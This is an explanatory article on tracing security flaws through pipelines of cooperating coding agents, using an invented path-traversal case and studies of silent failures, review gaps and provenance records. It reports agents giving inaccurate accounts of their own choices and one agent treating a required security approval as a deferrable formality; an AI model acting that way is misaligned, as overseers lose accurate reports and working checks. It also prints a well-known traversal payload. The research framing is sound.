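# Tracing responsibility for a harmful flaw through a pipeline of cooperating coding agents

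## How coding agents share the work, and what tracing a flaw means

A coding pipeline is a set of AI agents that build software together. Typically one agent plans the work, another writes the code, and others review and test it. If the finished program contains a security flaw, someone has to work out where the flaw came from, which agent could have stopped it, and which person or company is responsible for the damage. This is harder than ordinary debugging because the program may have worked exactly as its owners wanted until an attacker exploited the flaw.

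The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt. It describes a language-model agent as the model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls for and feeds the results back, in a loop, with no person steering each step. A coding agent has tools that let it read and edit files and run programs. Most programmers now use them. In the survey of more than 15,000 professional developers behind JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used one at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Only a minority use teams of agents so far. In the April 2026 survey behind Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 69% of respondents reported working with a single agent, 17% with several specialised agents and 16% with overlapping or coordinated ones.

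### The roles and what passes between them

Two designs from 2023 set the pattern for these teams, and both imitate a human software company. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) arranges five roles in a fixed sequence. A product manager agent turns the user's request into a requirements document. An architect turns that document into a system design, with lists of files, data structures and interfaces, and a project manager splits the design into tasks. An engineer then writes the code, and a quality assurance engineer writes tests for it. The agents exchange documents and diagrams instead of chatting, because Hong and colleagues worried that free conversation would distort messages as they were passed along, as in the telephone game. Each agent publishes its documents to a shared pool and follows only the kinds its role needs, so the architect mostly reads requirements.

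Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, kept the conversation but confined it to pairs of agents. Their system works through design, coding and testing phases, each divided into subtasks. For each subtask, one agent instructs and the other responds until they agree on a solution. The testing phase consists of a code review, in which a reviewer agent reads the program, and a system test, which runs it. Only the agreed solutions go forward to later phases, so later agents don't have to read the discussions behind them.

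*AgentMesh* (Khanzadeh, 2025) describes a later and simpler system, which comes closest to the division into planner, coder, reviewer and tester. The planner turns the user's request into a numbered list of subtasks. The coder takes these one at a time, along with any relevant existing code, and writes code for each. The tester, named the Debugger in the paper, runs each new piece in an isolated environment. If the piece crashes or fails its acceptance criteria, the tester patches it and tries again until it works or the permitted attempts run out. Once all the pieces are in place, the reviewer reads the whole codebase and writes a report, which in this implementation mostly flags issues for a human to check.

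| Role | Receives | Produces | Counterpart in MetaGPT | Counterpart in ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request | A plan or design | Product manager, architect, project manager | Design phase |
| Coder | The plan and existing code | New or changed code | Engineer | Code writing and completion |
| Reviewer | The code | A verdict or report | No separate role | Code review |
| Tester | The code | Test results, often with fixes | Quality assurance engineer | System testing |

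The order of steps varies (AgentMesh tests before it reviews), but in every pipeline an agent produces an artifact, meaning a plan, design, code, test or review verdict. At a handoff, that artifact becomes the next agent's input.

Handoffs keep each agent's job small, but they also let an early choice determine much of the later work. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes a harmless example from an early version of MetaGPT. Each role worked from the previous role's output instead of the task environment, so files piled up where the architect's design had put them rather than where the task expected them. Somebody will notice a misplaced file fairly soon, but an insecure design decision can pass from role to role in the same way without anyone noticing.

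A handoff also loses information. AgentMesh keeps a log of each agent's exchanges with its model, but no agent sees another's log. A reviewer that receives a function therefore can't tell whether the coder thought hard about it or copied it from an old file. Anyone who wants to find out afterwards needs the trace, the step-by-step record of an agent run's messages, tool calls, results and outputs.

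### What a vulnerability is, and why tests miss it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The definition in the CVE Program's *Terminology* adds that the flaw results from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the American standards agency, is broader and also covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. Under that definition, a pipeline in which no agent considers security would arguably be a vulnerability itself. The narrower definition is more useful for tracing because it gives the investigator a particular line of code to start from.

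A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability in one product, while a CWE identifies a type of weakness, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. A weakness with a single CWE number may appear in thousands of products, each with its own CVE if somebody finds and reports it.

Code can pass its tests and still contain a vulnerability, for reasons that have little to do with AI. A test checks whether the program produces the expected result on a particular input. A vulnerability is something the program does beyond what it should, usually on an input that nobody thought to test.

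In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) call code a silent failure if it runs and passes its tests but contains a vulnerability. They check agent-written patches at four levels. The lower two check whether the code parses and whether it passes the available functional tests. At the upper two, a static analyser searches the code for known dangerous patterns without running it, and a scoring rule estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the code, chiefly by looking for places where user input and a dangerous operation occur together. A patch that passes both lower levels but fails either upper one is a candidate silent failure, which a human reviewer then confirms or rejects.

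In one of their cases, for example, an agent had to repair code that built a shell command from external input, which let attackers inject commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous shell call in place. The tests passed because they contained only harmless inputs. Bai and colleagues ran all their agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model, so their study is a poor guide to how often current models make this mistake, but the tests would have had the same gap whichever model wrote the patch.

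### A running example

Suppose a company runs a customer portal and asks its coding pipeline for a new feature: customers should be able to download their monthly reports. (The company and the incident are invented.)

The planner's design is short. Take the file name from the customer's request, join it to the base folder `/srv/portal/reports`, open the file at that location and send it back. The coder finds an older invoice-download function in the company's codebase that works in just this way, and copies the pattern:

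```
path = join("/srv/portal/reports", requested_name)
return open(path)
```

We assume for this example that the coder would have copied it whatever the plan said. In a real case, somebody would have to establish this.

The reviewer's instructions are to check that the feature does what the user asked for. It does, so the reviewer approves it. The tester requests `march.pdf` and `april.pdf` and gets both, then requests a report that does not exist and gets a sensible error message. All the tests pass and the feature goes live.

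Some weeks later an attacker requests a file named `../../../etc/passwd`. In a file path, `..` means "go up one folder", so three of them lead from the reports folder to the top of the disk, where `etc/passwd` is the server's list of user accounts. The portal sends the file, and the attacker can then read any other file that the portal's process has permission to open.

This flaw is called path traversal and is listed as CWE-22. The first example in *CWE-22*, an entry by MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE list, is almost the same program. In it, a social network stores each profile in a file, joins the user's name to a folder path and opens whatever file results. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks path traversal sixth. Two short fixes are to resolve the path to its final form and then check that it still lies inside the base folder,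 or to give every permitted file a number and accept only numbers. The obvious fix, deleting `../` from the input, is risky because some inputs still contain a working `../` after a careless deletion, as MITRE's examples show.

The coder's and tester's parts in the story have a well-documented human precedent. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for one unsafe way of writing a small file server and confirmed, by attacking the programs, that 1,756 open-source projects contained an exploitable copy. The oldest copy they found dates from 2010. Developers commented under it in 2012, 2014 and 2018 that it was unsafe, and others replied that it was fine, in one case after testing it.

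Akhoundali and colleagues think those tests misled people because web browsers and the standard command-line tool `curl` remove the `..` segments from an address before sending it, so the attack never reached the server. Even if the tester in the example had tried `../`, it could still have gotten a false all-clear by sending the request through an ordinary client with default settings.

Chatbots of the time often produced the same vulnerable code. When Akhoundali and colleagues asked several of them for a file server without mentioning security, 76 of 80 answers were vulnerable to the attack. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 still were. Those models, which included GPT-3.5, are long out of date, so these results don't show how often current models make the mistake. But a coder agent that follows the patterns in an existing codebase can still reproduce its flaws.

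### The questions inside "who is responsible?"

After the break-in, the company's managers will want to know who is responsible. That question combines at least four others, which may have different answers.

To find where the flaw entered, an investigator can lay out the artifacts in order and look for the earliest one that contains it. In the portal case, the unsafe join already appears in the planner's design, before any code exists.

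**Whose change would have prevented it?** To answer this, the investigator needs a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had one step been different, which reading the artifacts in order can't establish. Fixing the agent that introduced a flaw may not be enough to prevent it. In the portal case, a safe design alone would have changed nothing, because the coder would have copied the old function anyway. A company that rewrote only its planner's instructions would ship the same flaw again.

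Who had a duty to catch the flaw depends on how people set up the work. The reviewer agent was told to check whether the code worked, and it did. If anyone failed in a duty here, it was probably whoever wrote those instructions, or whoever decided that no person needed to look at code that opens files for strangers. People can disagree in good faith about who has such duties. Akhoundali and colleagues used GPT-4 to write patches for the projects they had found to be vulnerable, and told the maintainers that GPT-4 had written them. They held that checking a patch is ultimately the maintainers' job, but a volunteer maintainer who never asked for a machine-written patch might disagree.

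**Who is legally responsible?** Only people or companies can be, because AI agents are not legal persons. Agents own nothing and cannot be sued, so the customers whose files the attacker read could not recover damages from them. Depending on the law and the contracts that apply, those responsible might include the business that ran the pipeline, the developer who approved the release, the vendor that sold the agent software, or the firm that trained the underlying model.

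The technical findings still matter to that last question because the agents in one pipeline can come from different suppliers. If the company bought its planner from one vendor and its reviewer from another, each vendor has an interest in showing that the flaw entered somewhere else or that its own agent could not have stopped it.

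## How a vulnerability enters the pipeline and gets past review

In the portal example, the planner left out a safety check, the coder copied an unsafe pattern, and the reviewer approved the result because it worked. Bai and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland found much the same sequence in real traces. Their study appears to be the only one so far that follows security flaws from role to role through a coding pipeline, so most claims about where such flaws start depend on it.

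### How the Tampere team looked for silent failures

The team gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems. Four were multi-agent pipelines (MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen and AgentCoder), and three were single agents, for comparison. Eighty-five tasks came from SecurityEval, a set of prompts that show the agent insecure code and ask for a secure version. The other 65 came from CVEfixes, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes, and those prompts named the weakness to repair. All the agents therefore had more warning than the ones in the portal example. Of the 1,050 runs, 20 crashed, timed out or stopped early, which left 1,030 valid traces.

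Each patch then went through the team's four levels of checks: parsing, functional tests, static analysis and an exploitability score. The static analysis used Bandit, a tool for Python code, and a patch failed if Bandit reported any high-severity issue.

The exploitability score gives a patch 2 to 4 points for each kind of outside input it reads and 6 to 12 for each kind of dangerous operation it contains. An operation's points go up by half if the patch also reads outside input, and by a further 30% if the operation matches the weakness in the task. If the original flaw is still there, the patch gets another 10 points. Each kind of safe practice takes off 2 points, up to a total of 10.

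Suppose an agent adds a length check but still passes text from a web request to the command shell. The web request counts for 4 points, the shell call for 10 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 19.5, and the surviving flaw for 10. The length check might take off 2, which leaves 31.5, above the 15 points at which a patch fails. Nobody attacks the program at this level, so a high score is a reason for a person to read the patch, not proof that an attack would work.

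In total, 252 patches passed the lower two levels and failed at least one of the upper two. The first author read them all, rejected 82 as false alarms and confirmed 170 as silent failures. Another author independently judged a sample of 35, and the two agreed fairly well (0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 170 cases don't give a general failure rate, because the team chose its later tasks partly to fill gaps in its categories and because Bandit misses some flaws.

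### Missing defences, weak defences and new flaws

In 82 of the 170 cases (48.2%), the agent left out a defence that the task needed, which Bai and colleagues call omission. In the most common form (42 cases), the code in the task contained a dangerous call and the agent kept it, as in the shell-command repair from the previous section. In another 22 cases, the agent left out an entire safeguard that the existing code contained no hint of.

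In another 52 cases (30.6%), the repair introduced a vulnerability that the original code did not have. In ten of these, the agent wrote a secret such as a password or signing key directly into the code.

The remaining 36 (21.2%) were cases of inadequacy, in which the agent tried to add a defence but an attacker could still get around it. One agent tried to prevent path traversal by comparing paths as plain text. In the portal, such a check might accept any path that begins with `/srv/portal/reports` and so also let through `/srv/portal/reports-internal/salaries.pdf`.

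These weak defences had the highest average exploitability score, 17.7, against 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introduced flaws. Bai and colleagues argue that a weak defence may be riskier in practice than none, because a reviewer who sees a check may assume the problem is already solved. That is plausible, but 17 of the 22 cases they rated as critical were omissions, so missing defences are not a milder kind of failure.

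### Most of the flaws appeared before the coder started

To name the originator of each flaw, the researchers read each role's output in order and picked the earliest role whose output showed the problem. One of their cases closely resembles the portal example. The planner split a request into reading a file and formatting the response, but did not mention that the file had to come from a permitted folder. The engineer agent joined the user's input to a base path without resolving the result. The reviewer agent checked that the feature was complete and approved it. The researchers named the planner as the originator because the restriction was already missing from the plan.

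They sorted all 115 multi-agent cases in this way:

| Where the flaw first appeared | Omission | Inadequacy | Introduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 22 | 9 | 0 | 31 |
| Design, mostly through a missing defence | 22 | 6 | 1 | 29 |
| Design, through a newly added flaw | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Coding, with no review afterwards | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Coding, other cases | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
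| Cases involving a quality assurance role | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 54 | 20 | 41 | 115 |

Planning accounts for 31 cases and design for 56, so about three quarters of the flaws were visible before the engineer agent began work.

The rule for naming the originator counts against early roles, so this doesn't mean that planners and architects are the weakest roles. A plan without instructions on safe file paths counts as flawed, although a human planner might reasonably leave that detail to the programmer. In many of the omission cases, the dangerous call was already in the code the agents received, so the "originator" was only the first agent that failed to ask for its removal.

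Choosing the originator also took judgement. The agreement score of 0.71 covers whether a case was a silent failure and which category it belonged to, but not which role started it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might assign some cases differently. They also did not rerun any pipeline with a corrected plan, so nobody knows how many of the 31 planning cases a better plan would have prevented, though it would not have prevented the failure in the portal example.

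The finding about reviewers needs a similar caution. Most of the multi-agent cases had an active reviewer, which rarely flagged the flaw. But if a reviewer had caught a flaw and the engineer had fixed it, the run would have ended with a safe patch and would not be among the 170. The study therefore doesn't show how many flaws reviewers caught.

### Different pipelines made the same mistakes

On 26 of the tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced a silent failure with the same CWE. These cases make up 107 of the 170, and on four tasks six of the seven systems failed in the same way. Because the systems' teams are so different, this overlap might seem to suggest that the underlying model is to blame and that the organisation of the team hardly matters.

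However, all seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini and received essentially the same task text. The overlap could come from the shared model, the wording of the prompts, or tasks that invite one particular mistake. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same pipelines on several models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test, or any repeat of the Tampere study with a stronger model.

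It is still reasonable to suspect the shared model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, warns that agents running on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coder may therefore fail to recognise the coder's mistake.

The nearest evidence from current models concerns single agents. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task several times, changing only the security of other code in the repository. In 96 tasks, the agent had to write a new web application in a repository with other finished applications. In another 20 pairs of tasks, it had to fill in a missing piece of a real C or C++ program at a spot with a known memory-safety flaw, while similar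 code elsewhere in the program was either more or less secure.

Every model tested wrote less secure code when the neighbouring code was insecure, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were added for the C and C++ tasks. In the web applications, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4% on average, compared with no neighbouring code. In the C and C++ programs, the share of secure answers was 35.4% lower on average with insecure examples than with secure ones. Telling the agents to be careful about existing code helped but did not solve the problem, and telling them to follow the existing style made it worse.

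Only the surrounding code changed, so the insecure examples must have caused the difference. A 2026 model could therefore quite believably copy an unsafe invoice function, as the coder does in the portal example.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, which suggests that an agent can write a flaw it would have recognised if asked to look for it. When asked to explain the code instead, the agents attributed the unsafe choice to another piece of code in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own choices may be wrong, so the controlled comparison is better evidence of copying than these explanations. Stronger models probably make the mistakes reported by the Tampere team less often, but they still make them.

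### How often later agents repair earlier errors

An early mistake matters less if later agents usually correct it. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how often they do. In its pipeline, a planner proposed an answer to a question, an executor answered the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic could keep or change the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and school-exam subjects.

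Each question has one correct letter, so Barrak could mark every agent's answer. An agent gets a "repair" flag if it received a wrong answer and gave the right one, and a "harm" flag if it received a right answer and gave a wrong one. The following rule then assigns the blame:

1. If the final answer is right, no agent gets the blame.
2. If the executor was right and the critic changed the answer to a wrong one, the critic gets the blame.
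3. If the planner was right but the executor was wrong, and the critic did not repair the error, the executor gets the blame.
4. In every other case, the planner gets the blame.

Suppose the correct answer is B. If the planner answers A, the executor B and the critic A, the critic is at fault, because the executor had already corrected the planner's mistake. If the planner answers A, the executor C and the critic D, the planner is at fault, even though neither of the others adopted its answer. When a question is too hard for all three agents, the planner is therefore blamed, although a better planner might not have prevented the failure. Barrak concludes that the great majority of unrecoverable failures start with the planner, but this rule for assigning blame accounts for part of that result.

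These are the repair and harm rates:

| Model | Executor repairs | Executor harms | Critic repairs | Critic harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

The repair rates are low partly because they are percentages of all questions, including the many with nothing to repair. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites the study as showing that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors, but the rates don't measure that fraction. Barrak describes the percentages as totals over all the experiments, but they match the counts for the school-exam questions alone.

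The eight pipelines answered 263 exam questions each, or 2,104 in total, and the accuracy figures imply that the planner was wrong 377 times. The two later roles repaired 179 of these errors but spoiled 30 correct answers, which left 228 wrong final answers, about two fifths fewer than the planner's total.

How much the other agents helped depended heavily on the planner. With GPT-4o as planner, the number of wrong answers fell from 213 initially to 84 at the end. With Gemini, it fell only from 58 to 57. A strong planner makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are probably on questions that the other agents also find hard.

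Barrak also compared two ways of passing answers between agents. In the simple version, each agent handed its answer to the next. The structured version checked each answer, passed it on in a fixed format and kept a record. The structured version did better in 17 of 24 comparisons, the same in two and worse in five, but the largest loss was 2.28 percentage points. The largest gain came on the programming questions, where a pipeline of only Claude agents went from 61.42% to 97.64%. Simple pipelines that ended with Gemini already scored 99.21% on those questions and gained nothing from the added structure. On the logic questions, the largest gain was 6.99 percentage points.

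Better handoffs may not have produced the large gains. Claude answered 53.54% of the programming questions correctly when working alone, but was wrong 3.94% of the time as the planner in the structured pipelines. The planner goes first and receives nothing from another agent, so a handoff can't explain that improvement. A change in the prompt or the answer format seems a more likely cause.

The bigger limit for software is the multiple-choice format, which Barrak acknowledges. All three agents answer the same question, so the critic can work out the answer again. In a coding pipeline, each role has a different job and there is no correct letter to compare with. A reviewer of the portal's download function is given working code and has to think of an attack that nobody has mentioned.

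Reviews in other multi-agent systems are often shallow as well. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely analysed 150 traces to build MAST, a list of 14 ways such systems fail, then applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Problems with checking the work made up 23.5% of the failures. In one example, ChatDev's agents wrote a chess program and made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but didn't check whether the game followed the rules of chess. Adding a check against the user's overall goal improved ChatDev's results by 15.6%.

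MAST covers visible failures, such as a broken game, but is less useful for showing what caused them. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that a person labeling a finished trace can't tell what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. A weak review lets a flaw through only when the code contains one, and they note that Cemri and colleagues often found poor checking in successful runs too.

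Later agents can overrule earlier ones, as Barrak's executors did, but in the Tampere cases they had little reason to. Bai and colleagues observed that later roles tended to judge whether the task was making progress and did not reopen earlier decisions about security. An engineer agent usually treats the design it receives as settled and builds it, and a reviewer then compares the code with the request. The flaw may therefore get through even if both do their jobs properly.

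### Handoffs keep features better than safeguards

Bai and colleagues suggest that handoffs preserve what the software should do more reliably than what it should prevent. They did not test this directly, but there is reason to expect it. If the planner forgets the download button, a test will fail or the user will complain, but if it forgets to restrict the file path, everything still works and no later agent gets a signal that something is missing.

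Requirements of all kinds get lost between roles. In *E2EDev*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several frameworks build 46 web applications with 244 detailed requirements, and four experts examined 360 of the generated projects. In ChatDev, one agent analyses the requirements, but the coder receives only high-level guidance from an agent in an executive role. ChatDev and a plain model with no framework left out the most requirements.

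MetaGPT's product manager agent had instructions to restate the user's requirements, but it repeatedly rewrote or shortened them. Hong and colleagues had chosen written documents for MetaGPT to avoid the distortions of the telephone game, but a document can pass on only what its author put in it. Missing requirements made up 25% of MetaGPT's failures in this test, and incomplete or inconsistent implementations another 31%. MetaGPT did so badly overall (with GPT-4o it met none of the requirements) that these figures may reflect that system more than pipelines in general.

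Liu and colleagues' most relevant finding for security is that many projects were mostly right but lacked input validation or error handling. They attribute this mainly to agents concentrating on the main features and gradually neglecting detailed constraints. The portal lacked the same kind of validation. MapCoder, another of the frameworks, partly avoided this by repeating the original requirements in later prompts, so the problem isn't inevitable. The study didn't test security, but a safeguard the user never mentioned should be even easier to lose than one on a written list.

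A requirement can also survive the handoff but lose its effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes an agent that correctly notes that a company needs a security review before it sends a document to a vendor, and that the approval is missing. The next agent is told that the approval is a formality that can wait until after the deadline. The missing approval is still on record, but it no longer prevents anyone from sending the document. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls a closely related failure "detection without consequence".

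Ordinary testing does little to make up for these losses. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites evidence that only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover anything beyond basic functionality, such as security or performance. That figure is for tests of software that contains agents, not tests written by agents, but a tester agent that learned from such projects would have seen few security tests to imitate.

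### Extra files add places for flaws

A pipeline may also create a vulnerability in a file that nobody asked for. MetaGPT and ChatDev often produce configuration files, build scripts and test code along with the requested program. All 27 Tampere cases in which the design stage added a new flaw came from these two systems. Of the 37 silent failures in configuration, 32 were new flaws. Functional tests may never cover these files, and usually no role is assigned to check them for security.

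These extra files may explain much of the difference between teams and single agents in the study. The four multi-agent systems had 115 silent failures in about 600 runs, or roughly 19%. The three single agents had 55 in about 450 runs, or 12%. Without the introduced flaws, the rates are about 12% and 10%. The comparison is rough because a system whose patches fail their tests more often has fewer chances to fail silently. The introduced flaws were also mostly less serious. Bai and colleagues rated 46 of the 52 as medium severity and none as critical.

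### Flaws inherited from earlier work

A flaw can also come from an earlier run than the one that ships it. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents build on their own earlier work. They collected 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped them into 100 chains, and had seven models fix the bugs in each chain in order. In one version of the test, every bug started from a codebase with the correct fixes for all the earlier bugs in its chain. In another, the agent worked from the code its own earlier fixes had produced.

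The share of bugs that the agents fixed fell from 58.9% to 36.5%. The two versions gave about the same result on the first bug in each chain, where there was no earlier work to inherit. For the later bugs, the researchers checked whether a model that had failed on its own codebase could fix the same bug on a clean one. With the standard agent setup, it could in 318 of 663 failures (48%). Agents vary from run to run, so a few of these failures may have been bad luck. But success fell for every combination of model and setup they tried, which would be very unlikely by chance.

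The earlier fix had usually done too little. In one chain, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later fix then failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to one shared file, changes that did too little outnumbered those that did too much by about nine to one. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which follows errors through successive stages of a project, the most common root cause was instead faulty logic, at about 57%, ahead of missing pieces and unnecessary changes.

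Letting the agent keep its earlier conversation made almost no difference on average (36.9% instead of 36.5%). The damage was in the code, and having the conversation history did not lead the agent to repair it.

These were functional bugs that tests could detect, and a single agent made all the changes. An inherited vulnerability is harder to notice because code that later tasks build on it may work perfectly. In the portal example, the trace of the run that built the report download would show the coder opening the old invoice function and copying its pattern, but not who wrote that function or whether anyone had checked it.

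## What the pipeline has to record

An investigator trying to connect the portal's flaw to the old invoice function needs evidence that the coder opened that function while writing the new one. This evidence is part of an artifact's provenance, the record of who or what made it, from which inputs, and when. A trace already contains much of this, but as one long list of steps from a single run. A flaw is easier to follow through several agents and runs if the record also links each step to the artifacts it used and produced.

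### Provenance as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a general standard for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013), long before coding agents existed. The standard defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file or a test result, so every artifact in a coding pipeline is an entity. An activity, such as writing a function, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

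Named relations connect these, all in the past tense because provenance describes what has already happened. The main part of the portal example looks like this:

```
planning            used            feature_request
design              wasGeneratedBy  planning
coding              used            design
coding              used            invoice_download.py
report_download.py  wasGeneratedBy  coding
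report_download.py  wasDerivedFrom  invoice_download.py
review              used            report_download.py
approval            wasGeneratedBy  review
```

Other relations cover responsibility. The coding activity `wasAssociatedWith` the coder agent, for example, and the coder agent `actedOnBehalfOf` the company.

An investigator can trace the vulnerable file back to the coding step, and from there to both the design and the invoice function. They can also trace forward from the invoice function to every other file that a later run derived from it, any of which may have the same flaw.

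W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a similar search. A blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and traces the chart's provenance back to a government dataset, a list of regions and the employee who compiled the chart on behalf of a chart company. The records come from several organisations, each with its own prefix for names. Records from different agent vendors could be combined in the same way.

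The `wasDerivedFrom` line is the most useful one in the portal graph and the hardest to record. Software can automatically log that the coder opened the invoice function and then produced the new file. But W3C points out that this doesn't establish derivation, since a painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas. The standard doesn't specify how to decide whether one thing came from another. In the portal case, comparing the two files would help because both contain the same unsafe join, but the model might have written that join without seeing the old function.

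### Adding prompts and model calls

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to AI agents. It adds entries for each tool run, model call, prompt and response, and for the model itself, including its provider and settings. It also links a tool run to the model calls that led to it, so an investigator can trace a file to the tool run that wrote it, and from there to the prompt and response.

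A programmer records a tool's inputs and outputs by adding a decorator, a single line above the tool's code that stores them whenever the tool runs. A wrapper around the software that contacts the model records prompts and responses. The agent therefore doesn't have to keep its own log. But a tool without the decorator isn't recorded, and a coding agent that edits files through an unrecorded shell command would leave a gap in the graph.

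Souza and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, intend the system for agent workflows in general. Their test case is a metal 3D printer. After each layer, an agent running on GPT-4o chooses the settings for the next one, partly on the basis of its earlier choices, so one mistake can affect the rest of the part. They describe five queries:

1. What is the full history of a decision, back to the first input?
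2. What did the agent decide at a given layer, from which options, and with what reasoning?
3. Which prompt and response produced a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision affect later steps?
5. Where did faulty data originate, and how did it spread?

For the portal, the last query would trace the flaw back to the invoice function and then find anything else built on it. The live connection to the printer was still under development, so the team demonstrated the queries on an imitation of the workflow. They did not measure how often the queries find the right cause. Their implementation records only an agent's name and ID, although the model can store versions. Months after the break-in, an investigator might know that "the reviewer" approved the file but not which version of the reviewer did.

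### The fields that settle a dispute

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single chronological record of technical events and human decisions. Each entry has an ID, a time, an actor, an event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and two hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the data. Human decisions get their own entries. For example, the entry for an approval or a risk waiver (permission to depart from the normal controls) records who gave it, the reason, and any conditions.

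*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log tool parameters and outcomes, plans the agent rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. When several agents work together, it makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, responsible for keeping their logs consistent. In the portal example, that would be the company, even if it bought every agent from a vendor. The evidence log in *KYA* (2026), a system for monitoring agents, also stores the messages in which one agent delegates work to another.

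None of these proposals is specific to coding pipelines. Applied to the portal, they suggest roughly these fields:

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Agent and model version, with settings | Has the vendor changed the reviewer since it approved the file? |
| Full input context: instructions, messages, files read | Did anyone ask the reviewer to check security? |
| Parent task and calling agent | Which request led to this step? |
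| Tool permissions | Could the reviewer open the rest of the codebase? |
| Tool calls and results | Which files did the tester actually request? |
| Hash of each artifact | Is this the file the coder produced? |
| Review verdict and exact revision reviewed | Did the reviewer approve the code that shipped, or an earlier draft? |
| Human approvals, with name, reason and conditions | Did a person see the code, and who decided whether one had to? |

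Existing tools often fail to record approvals. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a dashboard can record prompts and tool names but omit approval events and the caller's identity. LangGraph and OpenAI's SDK, two widely used toolkits for building agents, can pause a run until a person approves it, but *Right to History* (2026) criticises such mechanisms for leaving no verifiable evidence.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, would add a list of the party that developed, deployed or maintains each component. They also propose a formula for what the record should eventually allow someone to estimate. A party's causal contribution to a harm is

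κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had that party's relevant decisions been neutralised).

If the break-in was certain with the actual design and would still have been 70% likely with a safe one, the planner's vendor has a contribution, κ, of 0.3. In the portal example, κ is zero because the coder would have copied the old function anyway. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring.

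A log can preserve evidence of what each party knew, such as a vendor's notice that its reviewer does not check for security flaws, but no log contains κ, which Hu and colleagues call a theoretical anchor. Missing records make it easier for each vendor to blame another. Still, people routinely assign responsibility on incomplete evidence, so Hu and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that nobody can assign it without provenance of this kind.

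### A sample record

When the portal's reviewer passes the code to the tester, the record might look like this. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```
{
  "event": "handoff: reviewer to tester",
  "id": "run-0412/step-09",
  "time": "2026-09-14T10:32:08Z",
  "parent_task": "run-0412/report-download",
  "called_by": "orchestrator 2.3",
  "agent": "reviewer 1.4",
  "model": "example-model-2026-07-02",
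  "input_context": "sha256:91c4...",
  "permissions": ["read src/reports"],
  "revision_reviewed": {"report_download.py": "sha256:7a3f..."},
  "verdict": "approved: feature matches request",
  "human_approval": "not required (rule set by head of engineering, 2026-03-02)",
  "prev_hash": "sha256:e5d0...",
  "hash": "sha256:4b19..."
}
```

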